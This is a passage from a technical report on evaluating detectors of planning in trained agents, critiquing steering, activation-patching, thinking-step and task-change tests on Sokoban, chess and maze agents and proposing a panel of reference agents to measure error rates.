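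An evaluator can expose this false positive with two actions that lead to the same position. Suppose actions a and b both lead to a position worth 0.8, and c leads to one worth 0.5. If the evaluator lowers the shared position's value to 0.4, a planner should choose c, because a and b are now both worth 0.4. An agent that has a separate estimate for each action will choose b, because lowering the estimate for a leaves b at 0.8. AlphaZero's tree contains real board positions, so the evaluator can run this check by replacing a position's value wherever it occurs.

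### Steering the Sokoban agent

Bush and colleagues changed the suspected route in their DRC agent rather than the value of an outcome. They built levels with a short route and a long one, and tried to make the agent take the long one, which it normally avoids. In Agent-Shortcut levels, the agent can walk either route to reach the boxes and targets, while in Box-Shortcut levels, it can push one of the boxes along either route. They designed 25 levels of each type and rotated and reflected each level to make eight versions, for a total of 200 levels per type.

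At every step, the intervention added the probe's vector for "never" to the activations of squares on the short route. It also added the vector for the appropriate direction to the first square of the long route, until the agent stepped onto that square or pushed the box off it. An intervention succeeded only if the agent solved the level by the long route. The control used vectors from randomly initialised probes, scaled to a similar size. The table gives the average success rate and standard deviation, in per cent, for five probes of each kind.

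| Layer | Agent route, trained | Agent route, random | Box route, trained | Box route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 ± 0.5 | 33.7 ± 32.7 | 56.2 ± 1.4 | 31.5 ± 13.9 |
| 2 | 90.1 ± 1.9 | 29.8 ± 36.8 | 72.7 ± 1.1 | 30.9 ± 25.8 |
| 3 | 98.8 ± 0.0 | 27.8 ± 37.9 | 80.6 ± 2.4 | 4.1 ± 5.4 |

The trained vectors clearly work better on average, but the spread among the random ones is a warning. If several success rates have mean μ and the highest is M, their variance can't exceed μ(M − μ). For agent routes at layer 3, this means that at least one of the five random probes succeeded on 69 per cent of the levels or more. (The bound rises to 79 per cent if Bush and colleagues divided by five instead of four when they computed the standard deviation.)

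Random vectors can probably do so well because of how the levels are designed. The agent has only two routes, so anything that disrupts the short one tends to send it down the long one. Adding a random vector to every square of the short route may be enough to do this. At layer 3, random vectors rarely changed the box's route, so the 80.6 per cent for boxes is arguably stronger evidence than the 98.8 per cent for the agent's path.

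A detector with a fixed threshold of 50 per cent, for example, would therefore raise a false alarm for at least one random probe. A better threshold would be based on the controls, such as the success rate that only 5 per cent of random vectors exceed. Five random vectors are too few to estimate that rate. The five trained probes behave almost identically, so they amount to roughly one vector, and a vector with no special content would beat all five random vectors one time in six. Random vectors need no training, so an evaluator could easily test several hundred.

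The 200 levels are also weaker evidence than 200 independent levels would be, because they come from 25 designs. A success rate of 80.6 per cent has a standard error of 2.8 percentage points with 200 independent levels but 7.9 with 25. The true uncertainty lies between these two values, because the network may respond differently to a rotated level.

A threshold also depends on the strength of the intervention. Bush and colleagues multiplied the vectors by a factor α and found that success fell when α was too low to change the representation or so high that the activations left their normal range. The results in the table use α = 1, but the interventions on their ResNet needed α = 4. Fixing α at 1 might miss planning in a ResNet, while trying many values on each agent increases the chance of a false positive.

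The remedy is to choose the intervention strength on one set of levels, measure success on another, and put the controls through the same procedure. When Sandmann and colleagues steered Leela's chess network, they chose the strength on half of the puzzles, measured the solve rate on the other half, and did the same with 50 random vectors.

Even a perfect success rate would not show that an agent evaluates its plans, which is one condition for planning. An agent could look up a whole route in a table at the start of a level, write it into memory and follow it. If an investigator edited the memory, the agent would take the new route every time. The stored plan would control the agent's behaviour, but the agent would never evaluate it. A panel should include such an agent, because Bush and colleagues' steering test would probably label it a planner and a branch-value test should not.

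### Accurate probes with little influence

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) compared how well several probes predict behaviour with how well they control it. They trained their own DRC and tested it on a standard set of hard levels, where greedy play fails. They criticised Bush and colleagues' levels as toy problems that mostly don't require long-term planning.

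Their intervention adds just enough of a probe's vector p to the activations h to raise the probe's score to a target α:

h′ = h + p · max(0, α − h·p) / ‖p‖²

If the score is already above α, nothing changes. When a probe's possible answers are several directions, they also set the scores of the other answers to zero. They then counted how often the agent's behaviour changed as intended. For the "best of three" column of the table below, they tried all three alternatives at each decision and counted a success if any worked without causing a simple deadlock. The last column, calculated from their averages, gives the success rate we would expect from three independent tries.

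| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Average success | Best of three | Expected from three tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction in which a box will move | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% | 87.0% |
| Direction in which the agent will move | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% | 19.8% |
| Next box the agent will move | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% | 15.6% |
| Next target the agent will fill | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% | 13.2% |

The probe for the next box predicts behaviour slightly better than the probe for the agent's direction, but intervening with either has little effect on behaviour. Only intervening with the box-direction probe has a strong effect. A detector based on F1 scores alone would miss this difference.

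Taufeeque and colleagues introduced the best-of-three measure because the agent seemed to resist edits that would have got a box stuck. If so, the network checks an inserted move before carrying it out, which would be evidence of evaluation. But the values in the last two columns are so close that extra tries could account for the higher numbers. Comparing edits that cause a deadlock with edits that don't would be more informative. A simple reflex can stop an agent from pushing a box into a corner, so the comparison should include moves that make the level unsolvable only much later.

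The two Sokoban studies seem to disagree: Bush and colleagues found it easier to steer the agent's path than a box's, and Taufeeque and colleagues found the reverse. This could be because Taufeeque and colleagues edited only the square that the agent or box currently occupied, whereas Bush and colleagues also marked the whole short route as "never". When Bush and colleagues left out those marks and used only the directional vector, success fell far more for agent routes than for box routes. In both studies, then, the directional vector for the agent's movement had limited effect by itself. The network appears to plan mainly where the boxes should go and to fit the agent's path around that.

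Taufeeque and colleagues also looked for a representation of each plan's value but didn't find one. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans and select the one with the highest value. Without a value to edit, an investigator can't run the branch-value test in its original form on the DRC.

The later weight-level study of the DRC found that a dead end erases the last steps of a route, which suggests a substitute. An investigator could insert the signal for a dead end at the far end of the preferred route, without adding a wall to the observation. If the network evaluates routes as that study describes, it should erase the route backwards and switch to the competing one. The edit should have little effect if the investigator makes it on a route the agent has already rejected.

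Similar gaps between prediction and control appear in language models. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for truthfulness in a model instructed to answer factual questions deceptively. They broke the activations down into thousands of features, then ranked the features once by how closely they align with the probe's vector and once by how sensitive the model's answer is to them. The two top-200 lists shared only 22 features. Removing 16 of the shared features changed 13 per cent of the answers, compared with 6 per cent for 16 features that only the probe relied on and 1 per cent for random ones. The model still gave a valid answer every time, so the changes did not reflect a general breakdown.

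### Lookahead in a chess network

Chess provides more direct evidence about imagined futures. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examined Leela's policy network without its search program. The network has 15 layers and keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares. The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles and kept only those that the full network solved but a weaker version of Leela could not, which left about 22,500 difficult puzzles with a single winning line.

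Their main technique was activation patching. They ran the network on a puzzle and on a "corrupted" copy with one small change, such as an added or missing piece. Then they reran the original puzzle, but replaced the activations at one square in one layer with those from the corrupted copy. If the network became much less likely to choose the winning move, it must have depended on the information at that square and layer. They measured the effect in log odds, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the winning move.

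The important square was the one where the player's piece would land on the third move of the line, after the opponent's reply. Patching this square at layer 10 reduced the log odds by an average of 1.88, enough to lower a probability from 50 to 13 per cent. For comparison, Jenner and colleagues took the largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares other than the corrupted square and the landing squares of the first and third moves. Those maxima averaged 0.55, enough to lower 50 per cent to 37.

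They also found an attention head in the twelfth layer that carries the information back to the present decision. An attention head passes information between squares using 4,096 weights, one for each pair of squares. In this head, the weight from the landing square of the third move to that of the first was especially important. Setting it to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, while setting the other 4,095 weights to zero had a much smaller effect.

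The experiment comes close to the branch-value test because it damages information about a later move and measures the effect on the present one. But the inserted activations come from a board with a different arrangement of pieces, so they may carry information about the present position as well as future moves. A network that recognised a familiar tactical pattern without looking ahead would also need information about the square where the tactic's final move lands. Jenner and colleagues also selected corruptions that had a large effect on Leela and a small effect on the weaker network. This makes lookahead easier to find, but it means we can't use the results to estimate how often Leela uses it.

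In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Diogo Cruz extended the analysis to the fifth and seventh moves. The same attention head was often involved, and it appeared to respond to certain patterns of moves wherever they occurred in the line. The seventh move seems to be near the limit of the network's look-ahead, since a probe predicted its landing square poorly, though better than a probe on a random network.

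Cruz also tested positions with two good options, which is the closest of these experiments to a comparison of branches. He collected 609 puzzles in which Leela gave each of two first moves a probability of about one half. Each move began a different three-move line. Patching the landing square of the third move in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the first move of the other line, as a planner should when a branch no longer leads to a good outcome.

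This result shows less than it seems to, because the two first moves share nearly all the probability, so anything that makes one less likely makes the other more likely. It shows only that the probability Leela assigns to a first move depends on information stored at the square of a later move in the same line. Two pattern detectors, one for each first move, could produce the same effect. Cruz acknowledged that his experiments can't definitively distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

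The evidence is also incomplete for the opponent's replies. In both studies, patching the landing square of the second move had no comparable effect unless it coincided with an important square. Jenner and colleagues suggested that the reply may be obvious in most puzzles, or that removing the opponent's best reply may leave the first move as good as before. A branch-value test could check the second explanation by making the opponent's reply stronger, which should make a planner avoid the line.

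### When a working plan loses

Leela's lookahead also works in the puzzles described earlier whose solutions appear in a middle layer but not in the final output. Sandmann and colleagues used these puzzles to repeat Jenner and colleagues' experiments. The landing square of the third move was still unusually important, and probes predicted that move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent in puzzles that Leela solved. In one puzzle, setting the single attention weight to zero reduced the probability of the winning move from 5.8 to 1.0 per cent, although Leela would not have played that move in either case.

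Leela also has a separate output that estimates who will win. In 97.0 per cent of these puzzles, this output rated the position after the winning move higher than the position after the move Leela chose. Sandmann and colleagues also ran the search that produces Leela's training targets. On average, it gave 93.1 per cent of its visits to the winning move, so training would have rewarded the solution if these positions had come up.

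They attribute the failure to a learned, usually sensible preference for safe moves. The steering experiment described earlier supports this explanation, since it recovered most of the lost solutions. But the same steering also solved 34.4 per cent of the puzzles in a general set that no layer had previously solved. Puzzles often reward aggressive play, so some of the recovered solutions may come from a general push towards aggression rather than from restoring the lookahead's result.

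Since one label for the whole network can't describe these decisions, the evaluator needs to record separately whether the network evaluated a future line, whether that evaluation affected the move probabilities, and whether it determined the move. In the puzzle above, the network evaluated a future line, which affected the probabilities but didn't determine the move. A detector that measures log odds will find a clear effect, while one that checks whether the chosen move changes will find nothing. Both are working correctly, so the evaluator has to decide which of the three questions the label answers before counting errors.

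The definition of planning allows this choice because it requires a plan to influence the agent's action but doesn't specify how strongly. It would make sense to count a decision as planned only if a realistic change in the evaluation's values could change the move. Under this rule, some of Leela's lost solutions would count as planned because the final preference for safety was only slightly stronger, and others would not. An agent's score could then be the share of its decisions that meet the rule in a stated set of positions.

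### Pushing an action instead of a plan

One objection to the Sokoban interventions is that the vector for "left" may simply make the agent more likely to go left, without changing any plan. Tiwari and colleagues saw a similar one-sided effect in their language model. When they removed the 16 common features, 86 answers changed from "true" to "false" and only four changed the other way.

Bush and colleagues partly answer this objection with another set of 200 levels, where a box beside a corridor tempts the agent to make a fatal push. The agent solved none of these levels without help, but they report that their interventions allowed it to solve some. One type of intervention added the vector for stepping into the corridor to the square at its entrance. This edit doesn't specify which way to push the box, so the agent has to work out that it must move the box aside first. Other interventions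 did specify the push, so their success could come from steering the agent directly, as a joystick would.

Taufeeque and colleagues observed that the agent usually returned to a better plan when they stopped intervening. That fits an agent that keeps evaluating its options, but an intervention that controlled the agent's actions directly, without changing its plan, would also lose its effect once it stopped.

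A decisive test would use pairs of levels in which the same distant edit calls for opposite first moves. For example, the investigator could add "up" to a far square that the agent can reach only by going left in one level and only by going right in the other. A planner should go left in the first level and right in the second. If the edit acts only as a command to move in some direction, it would push the agent the same way in both levels and be correct in only one. An engineer could also create a known non-planner by training a reactive policy to obey a direction it receives as an extra input. A detector fails if it classifies this policy as a planner.

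### Effects that patching creates

Another objection, from Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues, is that patching can produce effects through a pathway that the network does not normally use. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, (a, b). a is 1 when the agent will go left and −1 when it will go right, but no later part of the network uses it. A positive b makes the agent go left, but b is always 0 in ordinary play, so the agent's real decisions come from somewhere else in the network.

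An investigator wants to make an agent that is about to go right go left instead, and patches along the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2. Copying the component along v from a "left" case (1, 0) into a "right" case (−1, 0) gives

(−1, 0) + √2 · (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1)

Now b is 1, and the agent goes left. The patch looks like a successful intervention on the agent's plan, but it has combined a number that predicts the move with one that can cause it, and the agent normally uses neither to choose its move.

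The best reply is to remove the suspected plan as well as insert one. In the example, setting a and b to 0 in ordinary play changes nothing, which exposes the illusion. Removal has produced large effects in both games. Jenner and colleagues weakened Leela's support for winning moves by setting one attention weight to zero, and in the weight-level study of the DRC, erasing the path channels greatly reduced the number of solved levels. But removal may also stop a network from working by taking away something it needs for a different purpose. Evidence from removal is most convincing when the agent makes the specific mistake that the missing plan would have prevented.

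Networks built to run a chosen algorithm could show how often this illusion occurs. The InterpBench training method includes a penalty that discourages unassigned components from affecting the output. An engineer could omit this penalty for some reactive agents and train in a dormant pathway, which can change the move but stays at zero in normal play. The share of these agents that a detector labels as planners would be its false-positive rate for dormant pathways. Running the detector with and without a removal test would show how much the test helps.

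### Maps that fit any algorithm

An investigator who claims that a network runs a search has to say which activations correspond to which parts of the search. In 2025, Denis Sutter and colleagues argued that such a claim is too easy to satisfy if this mapping can be arbitrarily complicated, because it can then match almost any network to almost any algorithm.

The maze agents illustrate the problem. Agent A compares the lengths of the routes from its square, while agent B looks up its move in a table. In a fixed maze, each length depends only on the square, so a map can assign lengths to B's squares even though B never calculates them. Suppose the investigator changes one of A's lengths and A turns left instead of right. The map can translate this change into moving B's marker to a square where the table entry is "left". B then does exactly what A does after every such change, although all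 the searching took place in the map.

One reply is to allow only simple maps, such as the linear probes in the Sokoban studies, though a strict limit can miss a plan that the network stores in a more complicated form. There is also no general rule for how simple a map has to be. The investigator should at least fix the map before testing it, and then test it on levels and combinations of changes not used to fit it. B's map would fail if someone blocked a passage, because it cannot work out the new lengths.

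Evaluators could use reference agents to choose how complex a map the detector should allow. They would need the pair of trained networks proposed earlier, which make the same moves, one by search and the other by looking them up in a table. The evaluator fits maps of increasing complexity from each network to the search algorithm and records how well they predict the effects of new interventions. Simple maps may fit neither network, and very flexible ones may fit both. The detector is useful only in the range of complexity where the map fits the searching network but not the table network. An evaluator who finds no such range should not use the detector to call an opaque agent a planner.

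## Detectors that vary thinking time or change the task

An investigator who cannot inspect a network's internals can still change the conditions it acts under. Giving the agent more time to compute before it acts should help a planner that has not finished planning. If the task changes, a planner should change its route as soon as it knows, while an agent with fixed habits has to learn new ones. Researchers used both tests before they had probes for plans, and neither test requires a guess about where the network stores a plan.

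### Extra time before the first move

Guez and colleagues tested whether trained DRC networks could use extra time. At the start of each Sokoban level, they replaced up to ten of the network's actions with actions that do nothing, now known as thinking steps, so the network kept computing while the board stayed the same. Across five networks run on the same 5,000 medium-difficulty levels, the thinking steps improved performance by about 5 per cent. A simpler recurrent network, whose memory has no spatial layout, did not improve, so memory alone does not guarantee a gain.

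In 1,000 episodes, Bush and colleagues held their DRC still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks, and used their probes to decode its planned route after each tick. The probes' macro F1 score rose over the ticks in all three layers.

The score measures agreement with what the agent did afterwards, though they interpret it as the quality of the plan. It would also rise if an agent gradually settled on a bad route. The probes were trained only on the last tick of each move, so the score at the first tick may be low partly because the activations there differ from the training data.

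### A reflex that needs time

A recurrent network can also benefit from thinking steps without planning, because its memory starts each level empty and may take time to settle. Suppose a reactive agent averages its input x with its old memory m at every tick:

mₙ = ½mₙ₋₁ + ½x

With m₀ = 0 and x = 1, the memory after n ticks is 1 − (½)ⁿ. Suppose also that the agent has a reflex to step away from a corridor entrance, which works only if m is above 0.9. After the three ticks of an ordinary first move, m is 0.875 and the agent blocks the corridor. After 15 extra ticks, m is almost 1, so the agent steps away and solves the level without considering any future states. Training might leave this flaw because most moves come later in a level, when the memory has settled.

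Bush and colleagues have evidence against this simple explanation. They varied the corridor's length in the levels with a tempting push at its entrance, with 80 levels per length. The agent solved at least half of the levels with two-square corridors without any thinking steps, but needed two steps to solve that many with ten-square corridors and three with fourteen-square corridors. A memory that settles at a fixed rate would cause the same delay at every length.

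The longer delays suggest that the computation follows the corridor. A reflex might also have to wait for information about the far box, but that information can arrive before the first action. A 14-square corridor has to bend to fit on an eight-by-eight board, so its far end is at most seven rows or columns from the entrance. The DRC's convolutions carry information one square at a time, straight through walls, and its three layers each update three times per move. These nine updates are enough for information to cross the board.

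The decoded plans are consistent with this. In the examples that Bush and colleagues show, the network first planned the fatal push. During the thinking steps, it extended a route backwards from the far end of the corridor, and it changed the push once the route reached the entrance. But a network that only counted distances outwards from the far box would have similar delays without storing a route, so the experiment is better evidence for a step-by-step computation along the corridor than for any particular form of planning.

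### Gains that appear during training

Bush and colleagues also examined when during training the agent starts to benefit from thinking steps. They tested each checkpoint saved during the first 50 million transitions on 1,000 medium levels, with and without five thinking steps. Checkpoints with more accurate probes solved more additional levels when given the thinking steps, as did checkpoints whose decoded plans improved more between the first and fifteenth ticks.

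We would expect this if the agent used the decoded plans to benefit from extra time. But many things improve early in training, and any two of them will be correlated across saved versions. The evidence would be more convincing if the two measures also rose and fell together from one version to the next, or if separately trained agents of equal skill showed the same relationship.

The relationship may also change later in training. In their study of probes and control, Taufeeque and colleagues trained a DRC for longer and compared its success rates with eight thinking steps and with none. Most of the benefit from thinking steps appeared within the first 70 million training steps. It grew a little until about 200 million, then stayed level on hard levels and slowly declined on medium ones. They speculate that the network had learned better rules for when to take its time on medium levels.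 If so, an agent can get better at planning while gaining less from the extra thinking steps.

### When a small gain could be chance

Bush and colleagues gave two other DRC designs five thinking steps. The design with one layer and nine ticks per move solved an additional 0.8 per cent of medium levels, and the design with nine layers and one tick per move solved an additional 5.3 per cent. They took both gains as behavioural evidence of planning.

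Whether 0.8 per cent is meaningful depends on how many levels changed in each direction. Thinking steps alter the memory the agent starts with, so it may solve some levels it used to fail and fail some it used to solve. If the extra time made no difference on average, each changed level would be equally likely to go either way. The counts below are invented and assume 1,000 levels. The p-value is the probability that fair coin tosses would produce a split at least this uneven, in either direction.

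| Newly solved | Newly failed | Net gain | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 0.8% | 0.008 |
| 20 | 12 | 0.8% | 0.22 |
| 50 | 42 | 0.8% | 0.47 |
| 75 | 22 | 5.3% | below 0.000001 |
| 200 | 147 | 5.3% | 0.005 |

A gain of 0.8 per cent is good evidence in the first row but almost none in the third. A gain of 5.3 per cent remains convincing even if more than a third of the levels change.

The 0.8 per cent may also overstate the benefit of thinking steps. In the experiment on saved versions, Bush and colleagues counted the levels that the agent solved only with thinking steps, without subtracting those it solved only without them. If they counted the same way here, the agent could have newly solved eight levels and newly failed eight others, for a net gain of zero. A count of newly solved levels can't be negative, so a detector based on it would tend to detect planning in any agent whose behaviour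 changes at all. The investigator should report the numbers of newly solved and newly failed levels, and compare both with a control that disturbs the starting memory without giving the agent more time.

The size of the gain also does not measure the amount of planning, because a planner that finishes planning before its first move has nothing to gain from extra thinking time. The two designs gain different amounts even though five thinking steps give each of them 45 extra layer updates. The first design gets 45 extra ticks through one layer, and the second gets five extra ticks through nine layers. The second design may gain more simply because its plan is less complete when it has to act. It has only one tick before an ordinary first move, and Bush and colleagues observed that it takes more moves to arrive at a plan.

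### Agents that take their own time

Some agents give themselves extra thinking time on their own. Taufeeque and colleagues found that their DRC sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, although it lost points for every step. They counted 13,702 such cycles in medium levels, most of which began within the first five moves. Giving the agent six thinking steps at the start removed about 75 per cent of the early cycles. When the researchers replaced each cycle with the same number of thinking steps, the agent followed its original path for at least 30 moves in at least 60 per cent of levels.

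They also trained new agents that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. As the penalty for standing still fell, these agents stood still more often, but the total number of steps they spent standing still or circling stayed about the same. This suggests that the agent circles to gain time.

The evidence about what the agent does with that time is weaker. The decoded plans improved by 0.96 F1 points per step during cycles and 0.60 points per step during other steps at the same stage of a level. But the plans in cycles had more room to improve, because they scored 51.1 at the start, compared with 68.1 at the other steps. As a share of the distance to a perfect score, the improvements were almost equal, at 2.0 per cent (0.96/48.9) in cycles and 1.9 per cent (0.60/31.9) in the other steps. The plans may improve at a similar relative rate whether or not the agent is circling.

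The thinking-step test can miss planning in an agent that circles to gain time. If the agent already takes all the time it needs, forced steps replace its own and the gain is small. Investigators should therefore count cycles as well as solved levels. The result also depends on the number of forced steps. In Taufeeque and colleagues' experiment, six thinking steps raised the success rate by 4.7 per cent, but more than 16 caused a slight drop.

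Where the extra steps did help, they mostly prevented early mistakes. On levels that the agent solved only with six thinking steps, without them it pushed the first box onto a target about four moves too early. Levels that needed more thinking also tended to have longer solutions. However, thinking time did not correlate with the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, examined. This is evidence against the DRC using a search like A*, but it could be using a different kind of search.

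### Agents that cannot use the time

A feedforward network has no memory, so it computes the same action from the same board however long the investigator holds the board still, and its gain from thinking steps is exactly zero. If the ResNet that Bush and colleagues trained does plan across its layers, the test will miss it. Feedforward agents should be scored "not applicable", because counting them as correct rejections would make the test look better than it is.

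Thinking steps don't help MuZero either, because it starts a new search tree at every move and discards any search it did while standing still. To give it more thinking time, the evaluator has to raise the number of simulations per move. Even then, the score may not improve. It doesn't in the Atari game Hero, so a detector that requires a gain from extra computation would classify MuZero as a non-planner there.

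### The two-step task

Tests that change the task come largely from research on animals and people. In the two-step task, which Akam and colleagues used in their simulations, researchers measure the stay probability, or how often the subject repeats its first choice on the next trial. They calculate it separately for rewarded and unrewarded trials, and for common and rare transitions.

In *Learning to Reinforcement Learn* (2016), Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues gave a version of this task to a recurrent network with 48 memory units. From the starting state, action 1 led to state X with probability 0.75 and to state Y with probability 0.25. Action 2 had the opposite probabilities. One state gave a reward 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent. They chose the better state at random for each episode of ten trials but never changed the transition probabilities. They trained the network's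 weights with a model-free method and kept the weights fixed during testing, so anything the network learned within a test episode had to be in its memory.

The network's choices followed the pattern that neuroscientists usually attribute to model-based control. When Wang and colleagues withheld information about rewards, its performance fell to chance. They suspected that it was using a model-free strategy that Akam, Costa and Dayan had described, which relies on a suitable representation of the task, rather than planning.

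Such a strategy could keep a count k, the number of outcomes that favour X minus the number that favour Y. A reward in X, or no reward in Y, is nine times as likely if X is the better state than if Y is. The other two outcomes favour Y by the same factor, so the odds that X is the better state are 9ᵏ to 1. Both actions are equally informative, so the agent has no reason to explore. The best policy is therefore to choose action 1 when k is positive and action 2 when it is negative.

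The table compares this counter with the two standard learners after a first trial with action 1.

| Outcome of the first trial | Model-free learner | Model-based learner | Counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common transition to X, reward | Stay | Stay | k = 1, stay |
| Common transition to X, no reward | Switch | Switch | k = −1, switch |
| Rare transition to Y, reward | Stay | Switch | k = −1, switch |
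| Rare transition to Y, no reward | Switch | Stay | k = 1, stay |

The counter behaves exactly like the model-based learner but never predicts where an action will lead. It needs only two fixed responses, one for each sign of k. Since it is also the best possible policy for this task, training would favor a network that implements it. Akam and colleagues described a similar agent that infers which hidden condition currently holds and has a learned response to each. Neither result shows how Wang and colleagues' network works, but both show that the choice pattern is not enough to determine whether it plans.

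Swapping the transition probabilities without warning would expose the counter. If X is the better state, the counter would keep choosing action 1, which would now earn a reward 30 per cent of the time instead of 70. A planner that learns the new transitions would switch to action 2. But a planner whose world model is fixed in its weights would keep planning with the old transitions and do as badly as the counter.

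### Changing the board

A Sokoban agent can see changes to the board, so it doesn't have to discover them by trial and error. Bush and colleagues added a wall after the first move to block a route the DRC had planned. The decoded plan changed to another route in all five examples they show. They also removed walls to open a shorter route, and the plan changed in three of the five examples. They conjecture that the network may treat some routes as complete and stop searching.

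An agent that keeps a working plan after a better one becomes available still meets the definition of planning, so a test that relies on the agent taking shortcuts could miss it. Ten illustrative examples are too few to estimate how often this would happen. Visible changes to the board are also a weak test of a reactive network, which may respond to them as it would to any unfamiliar level.

### LoCA regret

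In 2020, Harm van Seijen and colleagues introduced a test based on changes the agent has to discover, called Local Change Adaptation, or LoCA. It measures how quickly experience in one part of an environment alters behaviour elsewhere. For example, suppose a maze has two exits, one worth 4 points and the other worth 2. The test has three stages:

1. The agent trains from starting points all over the maze and learns to go to the first exit.
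2. The first exit's reward drops to 1. The agent now starts only near that exit and cannot leave the area, so it discovers the lower reward but gets no new experience of the rest of the maze.
3. The agent again starts all over the maze, and the evaluator measures how quickly it changes to the second exit.

A simple form of the regret over T steps is the sum of 1 − q(t) from t = 1 to T, where q(t) is the share of test episodes at training step t that end at the better exit. An agent that switches to the better exit immediately has a regret near zero. If q rises evenly from 0 to 1 over 10,000 steps, the regret is about 5,000.

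An ideal planner changes immediately because it combines the old map with the new reward. A simple model-free learner still has a stored value of 4 for going to the first exit from a distant square. If it moves this value 10 per cent of the way towards each new result, the value after n visits is 1 + 3 × 0.9ⁿ, which drops below 2 on the eleventh visit. With a learning rate of 70 per cent, one visit is enough. The regret depends partly on how fast an agent learns, so a fast model-free learner can have almost as little regret as a planner.

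Van Seijen and colleagues tested MuZero on a variation of MountainCar and found that it adapted poorly compared with ideal model-based behaviour. In 2022, Yi Wan and colleagues ran an improved version of the test on PlaNet and DreamerV2, two agents with learned world models, and found that both also adapted poorly.

### A planner with an outdated model

Poor adaptation doesn't show that these agents fail to plan, since MuZero and PlaNet both search in a world model before they act. If that model is outdated, the search will lead to an outdated route. These agents train their models on stored experience, which still includes many visits to the first exit from when it was worth 4. If the designers delete all the old experience, the network may forget the rest of the maze.

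Ali Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues tested this explanation in 2023. Their agents deleted stored experience only from the neighbourhood of each new observation. With this change, versions of PlaNet and DreamerV2 adapted effectively to local changes in reward. The planning method was therefore not the only obstacle, and may not have been the main one.

An evaluator could look for the fault directly in an agent with an explicit model. After the second stage, the evaluator would run the model along a route from a distant square to the first exit and read the predicted reward.

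| Predicted reward at the exit | Behaviour from distant squares | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| Still about 4 | Goes to the first exit | The world model is outdated |
| About 1 | Goes to the first exit | The search does not reach the exit, or outdated value estimates outweigh the new reward |
| About 1 | Goes to the second exit | None |

The case in the second row could easily occur in MuZero. If the exit is 30 moves away and the search looks only ten moves ahead, the choice depends on value estimates at the tenth move, which may still reflect the old reward. The evaluator can check for this by increasing the search depth or replacing the learned model with a correct simulator. If the agent then changes its route, it was already planning but with poor information.

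The test also applies to fewer agents than probes do because the agent must keep learning. A DRC with fixed weights cannot adjust to a hidden change in reward unless it can store the new information in its memory.

### Errors found on agents of known design

This report counts only decision-time planning as planning, so several of these results count as errors. The classification in the last column follows from each agent's design.

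| Test | Agent | Result | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay probabilities | Model-free learners simulated by Akam and colleagues | Model-based pattern | False positive |
| Gain from more search | MuZero on Hero | No gain | False negative |
| LoCA | MuZero and PlaNet | Slow adaptation | False negative |
| LoCA | Standard DreamerV2 | Slow adaptation | Correct rejection |
| LoCA | DreamerV2 with local deletion | Effective adaptation | False positive |

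DreamerV2 is listed as a non-planner because it uses its world model to train a policy (background planning), then acts from that policy without searching. If background planning counts as planning, the last two rows change to a false negative and a hit. Van Seijen and colleagues were trying to measure model-based behaviour, meaning fast adaptation to local changes, and by that standard all the LoCA verdicts are correct. They are errors only if someone uses the test to detect decision-time planning.

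The definition of planning also affects how to interpret results from thinking steps. A reactive agent whose memory needs time to settle partly meets the behavioural criteria of Guez and colleagues, but under the definition used here it would be a false positive. None of these studies gave thinking steps to a recurrent agent known not to plan, so the test's false-positive rate is unknown. An engineer could begin to measure it by training a recurrent network to follow a fixed table of moves and checking whether it also plays better after standing still.

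## Measuring error rates on a panel of reference agents

No published study appears to report false-positive or false-negative rates for any planning detector, including the thinking-steps test, on a set of agents known to plan or not to plan. Chung and colleagues came closest with their four Sokoban agents, but they measured how well they could predict each agent's moves and did not classify the agents as planning or not planning.

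Researchers have already applied planning detectors to language models without knowing beforehand whether those models plan. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of planning in 23 openly available models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) tests two versions of Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google.

Gupta and colleagues compared ways of locating circuits by testing them on their InterpBench networks, whose circuits were known. A planning detector needs a similar panel of agents. No one seems to have carried out the whole procedure below, so it is a proposal. Its numerical examples are invented except where they come from a named study.

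### The procedure

1. Write down the definition of planning, the label of each agent, the grounds for the label, and the unit of counting (agents or single decisions). Decide how to count a verdict of "not applicable".
2. Train planners, reactive policies and hybrids on the same levels, with the same observations and rewards, using many random seeds.
3. Match the planners and non-planners for skill and architecture.
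4. Divide the agents into one set for building the detector, one for choosing its threshold and one for the final test. Keep at least one whole architecture for the test.
5. Freeze everything about the detector, including the layer it reads, the format it looks for, the strength of any intervention and the threshold.
6. Have an analyst who doesn't know the labels run the detector on the test agents and file a verdict for each.
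7. Reveal the labels, then count misses among the planners and false alarms among the non-planners, with a confidence bound for each rate.

### Detecting recurrence or skill instead of planning

A detector fitted to examples can use anything that separates them. Suppose a panel has 20 planners that all keep a memory between moves and 20 reactive agents that all lack one. A detector that only checks for memory makes no errors on this panel. The evaluator can expose it by building a panel with ten agents for each combination:

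| | With memory | Without memory |
|---|---|---|
| Planners | 10 hits | 10 misses |
| Non-planners | 10 false alarms | 10 correct rejections |

Both error rates are now 50 per cent, no better than chance. An engineer could fill the four cells by running a search program on top of networks with and without memory, and by training both kinds of network to follow a fixed table of moves. The InterpBench training method might help keep other computations out of the networks that follow the table.

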